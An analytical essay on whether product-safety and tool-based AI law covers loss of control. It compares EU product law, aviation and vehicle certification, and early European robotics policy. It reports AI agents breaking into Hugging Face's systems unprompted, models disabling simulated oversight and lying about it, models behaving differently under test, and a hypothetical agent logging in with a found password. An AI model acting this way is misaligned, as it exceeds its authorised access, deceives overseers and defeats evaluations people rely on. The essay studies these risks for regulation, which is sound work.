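# Regulating AI as a product or tool, and whether such rules cover loss of control

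## What loss of control means and how product-safety law works

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly treat it as something that people make, sell and use. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, borrows its method from product-safety law. The maker of a lift, a toy or a medical device must show that it is safe for its intended purpose before selling it, and the Act requires much the same for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. British and American law relies more on the view that AI is a tool, so the risk comes from what people do with it and the user or the maker is responsible. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. It fits neither approach well, because the danger comes from things the system does that nobody asked for.

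AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps using tools and with little human involvement, have made the problem more urgent. Calling them agents does not imply that they have minds or legal status. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, without being instructed to.

### What counts as loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "loss of control" only for severe cases, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The report is a scientific assessment whose advisers include nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places loss of control among the malfunctions,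 along with ordinary unreliability.

Misuse is easy to separate from loss of control because a person directs the harm, as when a criminal has an AI system write malware. In a malfunction, the system fails at its task, for example by citing a precedent that does not exist or writing code full of bugs, whereas a system beyond control may not be failing at anything. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, made this distinction in a brief on the Hugging Face break-in, which Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes at length. A traditional system errs because it lacks knowledge, misreads a request or makes a random mistake, and greater competence often fixes the problem. A misaligned system's actions "consistently work together to achieve a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions", and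 greater competence can make matters worse. This is probably the most useful test available, and it is hard to reconcile with classing loss of control as a malfunction. Bengio and colleagues do class it that way, but within that heading they distinguish today's unintended outputs from scenarios in which a far more capable system undermines the measures meant to oversee it.

Loss of control also overlaps with misuse. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone could deliberately design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that AI should be freer, and that no one could then stop it. The same report lists three conditions for loss of control. The system must have the necessary capabilities and a propensity to use them harmfully. The third condition, which depends entirely on human choice, is that people deploy the system somewhere that gives it the opportunity,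 for instance with internet access or permission to run code.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the UN panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a failure of model alignment, and so sidelines established corporate liability. They have a point about emphasis, though the panel concedes much of this. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls neglect of basic cybersecurity practice the immediate lesson. Both descriptions can be true, because a company can be at fault for weak safeguards when its AI system does something nobody directed it to do. A court needs to establish the company's fault to decide who pays, while a regulator needs to know how the system behaved to decide what to test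 for.

Definitions of loss of control differ on whether a short, reversible episode counts. Under Bengio and colleagues' definition it does not, because people regained control without excessive harm or effort. The 2025 edition of their report was nearly as strict, requiring that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The UN panel sets no such condition and defines loss of control as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or ..." an autonomous AI system, however long that lasts. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice, as reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), similarly refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

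*The Missing Boundary* (2026), a paper on autonomous agents, is at the far end of the range because it counts a single action as loss of control. Control is lost when an agent executes an action that the operator has not authorised in the current state of the environment, the action changes something observable in the outside world, and no safeguard interrupts the change. An agent that deletes a single file outside its permitted folder meets this test, even if the operator restores the file a minute later. An agent that only states an intention to delete the file, or tries to and is blocked, does not. An auditor can apply the test from records of what happened, without any theory of the agent's reasoning. However, someone must have written down which actions are authorised, and operators rarely have for agents with open-ended tasks.

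Other sources treat loss of control as a matter of degree. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), in which one interviewed practitioner called the concept "poorly defined to date", says it varies in both severity and duration. The paper reports a scale from Apollo Research, a group that studies these risks, that runs from "deviation" through "bounded" loss of control, which is difficult but possible to contain, to a "strict" form that is permanent. On the separate scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, corrective measures stop working only at level 5. Chin (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, thinks the more basic problem is that writers on the subject seldom say what control is. He ties control to setting and achieving goals, which implies that people can lose degrees of control to ordinary AI and have long been able to. That may well be right as philosophy,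 but it is awkward for legislators, who cannot usefully prohibit something so common.

The wider definition works better for judging laws, with severity and duration stated separately. A regulator's orders will have no effect once control is impossible to regain, so a law that covers only permanent loss would apply too late to do much. The choice of definition also changes how one interprets the evidence. Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but they drew on work published before December 2025. The break-in of July 2026 would still fall outside their definition, because people halted it. The UN panel uses its wider definition and treats the same break-in as proof that all three conditions have now occurred together in a real system.

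### One machine through EU product law

European product law once set very detailed rules for each product. This changed in 1985 with the "New Approach", under which the law states essential requirements and technical standards supply the detail, according to *The Blue Guide*, a set of European Commission slides (Deli-Vidács, 2024). A 2008 framework made the system more coherent, and a 2019 regulation updated the rules on market surveillance. The Commission's manual, *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (European Commission, 2022), is key to interpreting the rules for goods as different as toys, gas appliances, medical devices and drones, though it is not legally binding, as the accountants' institute ICAEW (2022) notes.

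The Machinery Directive of 2006 sets the *essential requirements* for a bench saw and states them as results. The moving blade must not injure the operator, the saw must not start unexpectedly, and the operator must be able to stop it. Harmonised standards specify details such as how large the guard should be and how quickly the blade must stop. If the maker follows those standards, the saw is presumed to meet the law.

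The maker then specifies the *intended purpose*, the use for which it supplies the saw. Here, a trained adult will use it on a level floor to cut timber up to a certain thickness. The risk assessment covers this use and *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which the directive defines as use outside the instructions that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". For example, joiners take guards off to make awkward cuts. The maker has to anticipate this and address it by changing the design if possible, adding protection if not, and printing a warning only as a last resort.

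*Conformity assessment* is the check that the saw meets the requirements. For most machines, the maker does this check alone. Woodworking saws are on a list of more dangerous machines, so an outside body must examine a specimen or approve the maker's quality system, unless the maker has followed harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The maker then compiles the technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the *CE marking*. The mark is the maker's own statement that the product complies, though shoppers often take it for an official seal of approval.

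*Placing on the market* means supplying that individual saw in the EU for the first time, and the law firm Cooley (2022) describes it as the trigger for many of the requirements. A prototype on the maker's test bench has not yet been placed on the market. (The Machinery Directive also attaches duties to putting a machine into service, so a factory that builds a saw for its own joiners has duties too.) Once a saw is on the market, national authorities carry out *market surveillance* by buying samples, demanding the technical file and following up accidents. If the saw proves dangerous, they can order a *withdrawal*, which keeps unsold saws from reaching buyers, or a *recall*, which brings back those already in workshops.

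### The same steps for a software agent

Suppose a company sells small firms an agent for "office tasks". The agent runs on a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many distinct tasks and be built into many systems. The agent has an email account, a browser and a payment card, and it can write and run code.

To address loss of control, a legislator can easily write an essential requirement that people be able to stop the agent. Writing the technical standard to support that requirement is harder. An engineer can measure the gap between a guard and a blade, but there is no agreed way to measure an agent's tendency to pursue goals that no one assigned. Bengio and colleagues report that no combination of methods yet ensures the reliability that critical domains require, and that there is still disagreement over the capability thresholds at which safeguards should become mandatory.

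Defining the intended purpose is a separate problem, since customers buy the agent because its tasks are open-ended. If the maker states a narrow purpose, the documentation describes a different product from the one on sale, but if the purpose is broad, the risk assessment has no clear limits.

The most serious difficulty is with the concept of misuse. Suppose the owner of a firm tells the agent to cut the software bill, and the agent finds a supplier's password in an old email, logs in to the supplier's billing system and grants the firm a discount. The owner did not misuse the agent, and no component broke. Product law does address machines that slip out of control. The Machinery Directive requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. But the causes it addresses are faults in hardware or software, errors in the control logic, outside stresses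 and human error. It does not address a machine that disables its stop control to achieve its objective. In laboratory experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and, when confronted, made false statements about it.

Conformity assessment assumes that the unit tested behaves as other units of the same product will in use. This is true of a saw, which cuts the same way whether or not it is being tested. But according to Bengio and colleagues, AI models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment and find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

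Product-safety law is also harder to apply when a product keeps changing. Under the Blue Guide, the maker of a final product must foresee the risks of the software inside it when placing it on the market, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. Anyone who substantially modifies a product must have its compliance reassessed and takes on the original manufacturer's duties. A substantial modification to a saw is easy to see. But the maker of an AI agent may swap the underlying model every few months, while customers connect new tools each week, and it is not obvious which of these changes require a new assessment.

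Rules that apply only once a product is placed on the market may also apply too late. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing evaluation inside the company that built them. Such rules do not cover this internal use, meaning a developer's own use of a model before or without offering it to anyone else.

Withdrawal and recall can be faster and more complete for AI than for physical products such as saws, because a company that runs an agent on its own servers can switch it off for every customer in an afternoon. That advantage disappears when the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because others can then run copies that nobody can recall. It would also disappear if an agent copied itself elsewhere, although Bengio and colleagues found that models could not yet reliably complete key steps of doing so.

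Bellogín, Giudici and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI* that the AI Act only partially addresses the risks of agents, which can develop unpredictably and interact with one another. "Partially" seems right, because the gaps are of different kinds. Parliaments could move the trigger to an earlier date or widen the definition of misuse by redrafting a few articles, but redrafting won't produce a test that reliably predicts what an agent will do after testing.

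### Product, service, use, model, company

Product law is only one way to regulate the office agent. Its duties apply to the thing supplied and fall mainly on the maker, who must do most of the work before the sale. A law on services covers a continuing activity, so the operator has duties for as long as the agent runs. A regulator can order the operator to suspend the service without having to decide whether last week's update created a new product.

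A use-based rule applies to particular sectors or tasks, regardless of the underlying model. Employment rules apply when the firm has the agent screen job applicants, but not when the same agent tidies a spreadsheet. Such rules suit harms tied to a particular setting, like discrimination in hiring. They suit loss of control less well, because an agent that exceeds its instructions may act outside the setting the rule covers.

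Regulating the model means acting earlier, on the trained system before anyone gives it access to email or a payment card. A developer can test for dangerous capabilities and propensities at that stage, but not for permissions that customers grant later. For similar reasons, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI now argues that the governance challenge is moving from models to agents. Regulating the company means placing duties on the developer as an organisation, covering how it secures its laboratories, what it reports and who inside it may halt a test. This comes closest to what Tucker and colleagues want, and it can cover internal use without treating that use as a sale.

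Actual statutes mix these objects, often within a single article, so the label on a law is a poor guide to its reach. Four questions do better:

1. What does the law regulate: a product, a service, a use, a model or a company?
2. When do duties begin? A law that starts at the first sale leaves out training, testing and internal use.
3. Whose behaviour must the risk analysis cover? It may cover only what users do, including foreseeable misuse, or also model propensity, which is what a model tends to do as distinct from what it is able to do.
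4. What stops the system? Somebody needs the legal power to order a halt, and somebody needs a technical means of carrying it out that still works when the system's own actions get in the way.

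## How aircraft and vehicle automation is certified, and what carries over to AI

Regulators were approving machines that act on their own long before anyone drafted a law on AI. An autopilot corrects an aircraft's course, and a lane-keeping system steers a car, without input from the pilot or driver. The methods for approving these systems are the most developed part of product-safety law, so they are a fair test of how far such law can go towards covering loss of control. This section starts with aviation because it is the stricter of the two fields.

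### How rarely an aircraft system may fail

An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until an authority has certified the design. In the United States that authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose rule for airliner systems is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. The FAA's advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one accepted way to meet the rule. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a counterpart, AMC 25.1309, with matching failure categories and probabilities.

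The manufacturer first lists what the aircraft's systems do, such as displaying airspeed or moving the tail surfaces. For each function, engineers ask what would happen if it stopped or malfunctioned, and in which phase of flight that would matter most. They call each answer a *failure condition* and classify it by its effect on the aircraft, the crew and other people. Conditions with more severe effects must be less likely to occur.

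| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Expected events in 75 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 75,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 750 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | 7.5 |
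| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 0.075 |

The last column assumes a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, and a single failure condition that occurs exactly as often as the rules allow. An expected 0.075 events means about a 7% chance that the condition occurs at least once in the life of the fleet. This helps quantify the FAA's verbal standard that a catastrophic condition must not be expected to occur during the operational life of the aircraft type.

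The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to a rough calculation for Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that systems on the new aircraft should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. It was impractical to check this by adding up every hazard, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each one a rate of one in a billion per flight hour. If all 100 occurred at exactly that rate, the fleet in the table would suffer 7.5 catastrophic accidents. The FAA says that the figures are not accident-rate goals, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

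A low calculated probability of failure is also not enough for certification. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and designers must assume that any one part will fail during any one flight, however unlikely that is. The calculations therefore concern combinations of failures, and they depend heavily on whether those failures are independent. Suppose a function has two channels, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both on the same one-hour flight is 1 in 10 billion, well inside the limit. But if a fault in a shared power supply knocks out both channels once in 10 million hours, that fault alone puts the risk at 100 times the limit, and making each channel more reliable would not reduce the risk from that fault. The FAA therefore treats any group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are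 independent.

Regulators also pay special attention to hidden failures, because a backup that has failed unnoticed offers no protection. The manufacturer must design the system to avoid them where that is practical. Otherwise, the usual target is to check often enough that the chance of a hidden failure being present stays below 1 in 1,000.

### Software and machine learning

These probabilities suit parts that wear out or break at random. Software doesn't fail that way, because a mistake in the code is a design error that will appear whenever the right conditions arise. The FAA accepts that complex systems have too many possible states to test them all, so it relies on *development assurance*, which is evidence that the developer worked in a way that would catch errors. It requires more evidence where an error could do more harm.

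Aircraft software is usually certified under DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011. It has five levels, from A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophe, down to E, for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to a requirement. At level A they must also show that their tests exercised every condition in every decision, and that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For example, if the code deploys the thrust reversers only when the wheels are on the ground and the throttles are at idle, the tests must show that changing either condition alone can change whether the reversers deploy.

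None of this produces a failure rate for the software, and the standard contains no claim that it does. People who want AI to meet aviation's one-in-a-billion target tend to miss that aviation has no such number for its own software and relies on disciplined development instead.

Machine learning undermines this approach to certifying software. Engineers can write a requirement that a camera system recognise a runway, but no line of code in a trained network implements it, because the behaviour comes from millions of numerical weights set during training. Tests that run every line of the program are easy to pass and prove very little, since the same few lines of arithmetic run whatever the network has learned.

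EASA is trying to fill this gap. Its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, covers AI that assists a person and AI that works alongside one. A 2026 EASA paper describes assurance for such systems as evidence that the system performs its intended function safely and reliably within a declared operational domain. The evidence covers the training data as well as the program, including how the developer selected and labelled the data and how representative they are. For the runway camera, the domain might be approaches to paved runways, in daylight and below a certain height, and an assessor would check that the training images cover it.

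EASA opened its first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, for consultation on 10 November 2025, as the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) records. It responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA says it should also allow later use of AI in other parts of aviation. The proposal is generic. EASA planned a second one for 2026 to fit the framework into the rules for particular fields, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA, perhaps the regulator with the most relevant experience, has begun with AI that has a specific job, a declared domain and a person working with it.

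### The 737 MAX and the assumed pilot

A human operator makes an automated system safer only if the operator can do what the safety analysis requires. Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX relied on pilots to do more than they could, and 346 people died in two crashes.

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier versions and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS acted when either of two sensors indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

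Boeing classed unintended activation of MCAS as a major failure condition. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily notice the movement, correct it immediately and, if it continued, follow a memorised procedure. FAA guidance permitted these assumptions. Boeing also checked them with pilots in a simulator, but it moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore had only the stabiliser movement to deal with, while on the real flights the faulty sensor also set off a stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

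The classification had large practical effects. By October 2018, about 250 of the aircraft were in service and had flown roughly 500,000 hours in total. Over that many hours, the guidance would have allowed an expected five unwanted activations at the limit for a major condition, but only 0.0005 at the limit for a catastrophic one. The classification also meant Boeing could let MCAS act on a single sensor, because the ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions.

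On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. The plane's MCAS software had pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots did not fully counter the last few inputs. A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They took more than three and a half minutes to work out what was happening, then cut electric power to the stabiliser and landed safely. FAA guidance had let Boeing assume that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

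Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. Flight data suggest that an Ethiopian Airlines crew used the switches the following March. This stopped MCAS, but the aircraft was already so far out of balance that the pilots could barely fly it and had to keep pulling hard on the controls to hold it level. The data also suggest that someone restored the power about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

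The investigations all found flaws in how Boeing assessed the safety of MCAS. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including failures outside Boeing (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). AirlineRatings quotes their finding that the assumptions about crew response "turned out to be incorrect" and were inconsistent with the hazard classification of major. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots, and its concern about the assessment method led it to recommend that the FAA check other manufacturers' aircraft too. A panel of international regulators found that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function (Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*).

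MCAS had no goals of its own and acted as specified on a false sensor reading. It still fits the wider definition of loss of control, because for several minutes trained pilots could not reliably direct or stop it. A law that relies on human oversight, as Article 14 of the AI Act does, could rest on the same mistaken assumption that people will be able to intervene.

Under the 2024 circular, which carries out an instruction from Congress, manufacturers must verify that pilots will recognise an alert and can reasonably be expected to act on it in time. That is a clear improvement, although the FAA still does not think it feasible to assign a probability to crew error. If pilots can recognise the alert and the task is not too demanding, manufacturers may still assume in their analysis that the pilots complete it.

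### Cars and the ten-second handover

Road-vehicle rules state more openly how work is divided between person and machine. SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At level 0 the person does all the driving. A level 1 system helps with either steering or speed, and a level 2 system handles both, but the driver must watch the road. At level 3 the system does all the driving and the person may look away, but must be ready to take over on request. A level 4 system needs no one to take over because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. A level 5 system does the same with no limit on where or when the car can drive.

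Up to level 4, every system has an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which its designers intend it to work. These can include the type of road, speed, weather, time of day and area on a map. A robotaxi may be a level 4 vehicle in the part of a city its operator has mapped, but not be approved to drive itself a kilometre outside it. A useful description of a system therefore includes both its domain and its level, which is how driving is divided between the human and the system.

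UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, applies this to level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It originally limited speeds to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h. The car must monitor whether the driver is available, using signs such as eye and head movements. When it approaches the edge of its domain, or something fails, it issues a *transition demand* asking the driver to take over. It keeps driving in the meantime and must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car waits at least ten seconds after the demand before starting a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, in which it slows down with its hazard lights on until it stops. If the fault is severe, it can start the manoeuvre immediately.

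At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. It is debatable whether ten seconds is long enough for someone absorbed in a film to understand the traffic around them, but the design does not depend on a timely human response in the way that Boeing's did. Regulation 157 provides for drivers who fail to respond by requiring the car to bring itself to a stop.

Stopping can cause harm, though. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Its designers intended it to pull over after a collision, but that was the wrong thing to do with a person underneath.

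### Safety cases and the UN rules of 2026

A timed handover works for a motorway system with a driver in the seat. For a vehicle with no driver, regulators would have to write a test for every situation on every kind of road, and they have mostly stopped trying. UN News's *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The rules rely on a *safety case*, which the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The rules set no single performance figure that a vehicle must reach.

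A safety case starts with a claim, such as that the car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians in the conditions it is designed for. The manufacturer breaks the claim into parts: the sensors detect a person at night, the software brakes early enough, and a monitor detects sensor failures. Each part needs evidence from simulation, test tracks or public roads, and each depends on assumptions, such as clean sensors and a current map. An assessor can then focus on the weakest part. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the manufacturer also needs a safety management system, meaning the internal procedures and responsibilities that keep the argument true over time. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists guidance prepared for the new UNECE rules, which covers normal, critical and failure situations and monitoring after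 vehicles are on the road.

The rules do not yet have full legal effect, although news reports call them "adopted". The forum approved two texts. One is a global technical regulation, which countries have to write into their own law. The other is UN Regulation 185, under which participating countries recognise each other's approvals. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) sent governments a notice in which Regulation 185 is still labelled a draft. It will take effect only if six months pass without objections from more than a fifth of the participating countries, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027.

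Safety cases have a mixed history. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, reasoning that operators understood their own hazards better than inspectors did. But a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. The quality of a safety case therefore depends on having a reviewer whose job is to doubt it.

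### A company that answers for the driving

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further on responsibility than the UN rules do. Before a car can legally drive itself on British roads, the government must authorise it, and a company must act as its *authorised self-driving entity*. That company must be of good repute and financially sound, and it is generally responsible for how the car drives. The safety principles behind authorisation must aim for cars that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

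The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, that person is generally immune from prosecution for driving offences such as speeding or running a red light. They remain responsible for things like insurance, and they can lose the immunity if they ignore a proper request to take over. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator also has duties.

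The company's duties continue after authorisation. Regulators can demand information, impose fines and suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and statutory inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame. It is a crime for the company to withhold safety information or give false information. The Cruise accident suggests why that matters. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because, officials said, Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The British scheme is mostly not yet in use, and the government said in June 2025 that it would bring the full Act into operation in the second half of 2027.

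This approach is attractive for AI because nobody has to decide whether the car is an agent or prove that an engineer was careless. The legal test is how the car drove, and the law already specifies which company is responsible.

### What carries over to AI

Every test and probability described here applies to a bounded domain. An airliner's manual gives its flight envelope, and an automated car has a list of the roads and weather in which it is designed to drive itself. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable boundary because its tasks are open-ended.

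A particular deployment can have an operational design domain, however. The firm with the office agent could restrict it to reading invoices in one folder and proposing payments of up to €500 for a clerk to approve, and an assessor could examine that. But something other than the model must enforce the limits, such as the permissions on its account. Unlike a car's lane-keeping function, the agent can write code and look for a way around its limits, so the enforcement has to withstand such attempts.

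Very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate by testing. A statistical rule of thumb is that if a system completes n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. Showing a rate below one failure per billion hours this way would take three billion hours, or about 340 years of continuous flying by 1,000 aircraft. Aviation engineers avoid this by measuring components and combining the results. AI agents are easier to test this way because a company can run three million tasks in parallel, perhaps in days, and if none leads to a harmful action, conclude with the same confidence that such actions occur in fewer than one task in a million.

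The result holds only if the test tasks resemble the real ones, the model stays the same afterwards, and it behaves in the test as it will in use. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from deployment, which undermines the third condition. The same problem came up in product law in 2015, when US regulators accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only during it. Researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road, and Europe later added road tests to its approval rules. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model might behave differently under test without anyone having intended it. This would resemble the hidden failures that concern aviation regulators, except that no known inspection reliably finds it.

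Reporting from service carries over more easily, since AI agents leave detailed logs. Someone has to be able to read those logs, which is impossible once other people run copies of a published model on their own machines. The logs must also be kept out of the agent's reach, as a flight recorder is kept out of the pilots' reach. Reports also have to lead to a response that matches the fault. The FAA had good data on the Lion Air crash within days and acted on it, but its response did not prevent the second crash.

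Naming a responsible company is probably the easiest part to copy. The British Act works because one company takes responsibility for the whole car and can change how it drives. An AI agent may involve a model developer, a firm that built the agent and a customer who gave it a payment card, so a legislator would have to choose one of them or divide the duties precisely. The Act's duties also start only with authorisation, so a similar AI law would not apply while a developer was using a model only internally.

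Aviation has a useful answer to that last problem, though writers on AI seldom mention it. In the United States, a manufacturer needs an experimental certificate to test-fly a prototype, with limits on where the aircraft flies and who is on board, because a crash can harm bystanders. The AI equivalent would be to require permission for certain tests long before any sale, with conditions on network access and monitoring. Such a rule would have covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

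### Could aviation-style certification work anyway?

A good safety case for an AI model starts from the fail-safe principle rather than the one-in-a-billion figure. Aircraft designers assume that a part will fail and show that the aircraft survives, so they don't have to prove that the part is reliable before using it. An AI developer could assume that the model will eventually do the worst thing its permissions allow, then show that permissions, monitoring and a shutdown mechanism would contain the damage. The developer could make this argument without explaining how the model reasons or claiming that it has good intentions.

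Supporters can add that aviation regulators also acted without certainty. The Concorde figures rested on guesses, and regulators tightened the method as they learned. When good data do not exist for a novel system, the FAA can have the manufacturer build in extra margin and gather the missing evidence in service. Sorting possible failures by severity before arguing about their likelihood would improve most discussions of AI risk, whatever one thinks of the probability estimates.

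Fail-safe design depends on safeguards being independent of the failures they guard against. A capable model that pursues the wrong goal may undermine that independence by seeking out and using a gap in its monitoring, which a cracked pipe cannot do. The model and the safeguard then fail from a common cause. Using a second copy of the model as the monitor makes this worse, since both copies may share the same flaw. The FAA's circular does not cover this kind of problem. It defines a failure as an event after which a part no longer functions as intended, and it excludes sabotage and similar deliberate acts from the external events an applicant must consider. Aviation handles attackers through separate security standards.

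The objection holds for general-purpose models with broad permissions, but not for narrow deployments. A model that reads scans or checks invoices, within limits enforced by other software, could have a safety case much like a vehicle's. For an agent with open-ended tasks, the assessor would also have to use methods from security testing, having skilled people and other AI systems try to defeat the safeguards, and repeat the tests after each significant update. The FAA already expects manufacturers to reassess any modification to a certified aircraft, but this is practical because aircraft designs change slowly. An AI company that replaces its model every few months would have to slow down or persuade the regulator that evidence from the previous model still applies.

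## How Europe came to treat AI as a product, 2010 to 2021

An autopilot did not need its own legal category, because it was part of an aircraft and the manufacturer was responsible for it. European lawmakers had to decide how the law should classify robots and AI systems, and some of them briefly considered treating the most autonomous machines as something like persons.

### Robots as tools and products

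In September 2010, two British research councils invited people from technology, industry, law and the arts to discuss robots. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) sets out the five principles the group drew up and first published online in 2011. The group rejected Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which tell robots to protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves, and argued that real laws must address the people who design, sell and use robots. Their principles describe robots as tools and products, and humans as the responsible agents. The group also wanted anyone to be able to find out who is responsible for a given robot, perhaps through a register like the one for cars.

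Part of the motive was public relations. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that the funders feared the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. Calling robots products was also meant to stop manufacturers from escaping liability by claiming that robots are a special kind of thing. In her view, a robot's maker should have the same responsibility as the maker of a car or a power tool.

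The group knew that robots might learn and change their behaviour, and said that designers sometimes had to plan for this. They also said that one or more humans would always be responsible if a robot broke the law. This assigns blame but gives no method for keeping control of a machine that learns. For safety, the group pointed to existing standards and tests for household appliances and toys, and wanted similar ones for robots. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, saw a difficulty with holding only humans responsible, because using a robot then replaces a responsible agent with a machine that is not one, and somebody has to work out the consequences.

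### The electronic person

The European Parliament came close to the opposite view. Its legal affairs committee produced a draft report in May 2016 under Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, and the full Parliament passed the resulting resolution in February 2017 by more than three votes to one. Parliament asked the Commission to propose legislation, but the resolution was not binding.

The European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) mainly concerns compensation. Under existing law, someone was liable for harm done by a robot if the harm could be traced to them and they could have foreseen and avoided it. A victim could also sue the manufacturer, but had to prove that the product was defective. A robot that learned from its own experience might cause harm that no one could have foreseen, without being defective, and the victim might then get no compensation. The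 resolution states that the more autonomous robots are, the less they can be considered "simple tools in the hands of other actors".

The Parliament asked the Commission to consider several remedies, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and limited liability for those who paid into the fund. The last was a legal status, to be created "in the long run", that would make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused. The same resolution says that, for now, responsibility must lie with a human.

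Some passages come close to addressing loss of control. Members wanted humans to have control over intelligent machines "at all times", and advanced robots to carry a black box recording what they did and why. A model licence annexed to the resolution advised designers to build in kill switches. However, the resolution's criteria for a smart robot included "at least a minor physical support", so an agent that exists only as software, like the office agent, might not have qualified.

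### The open letter of 2018

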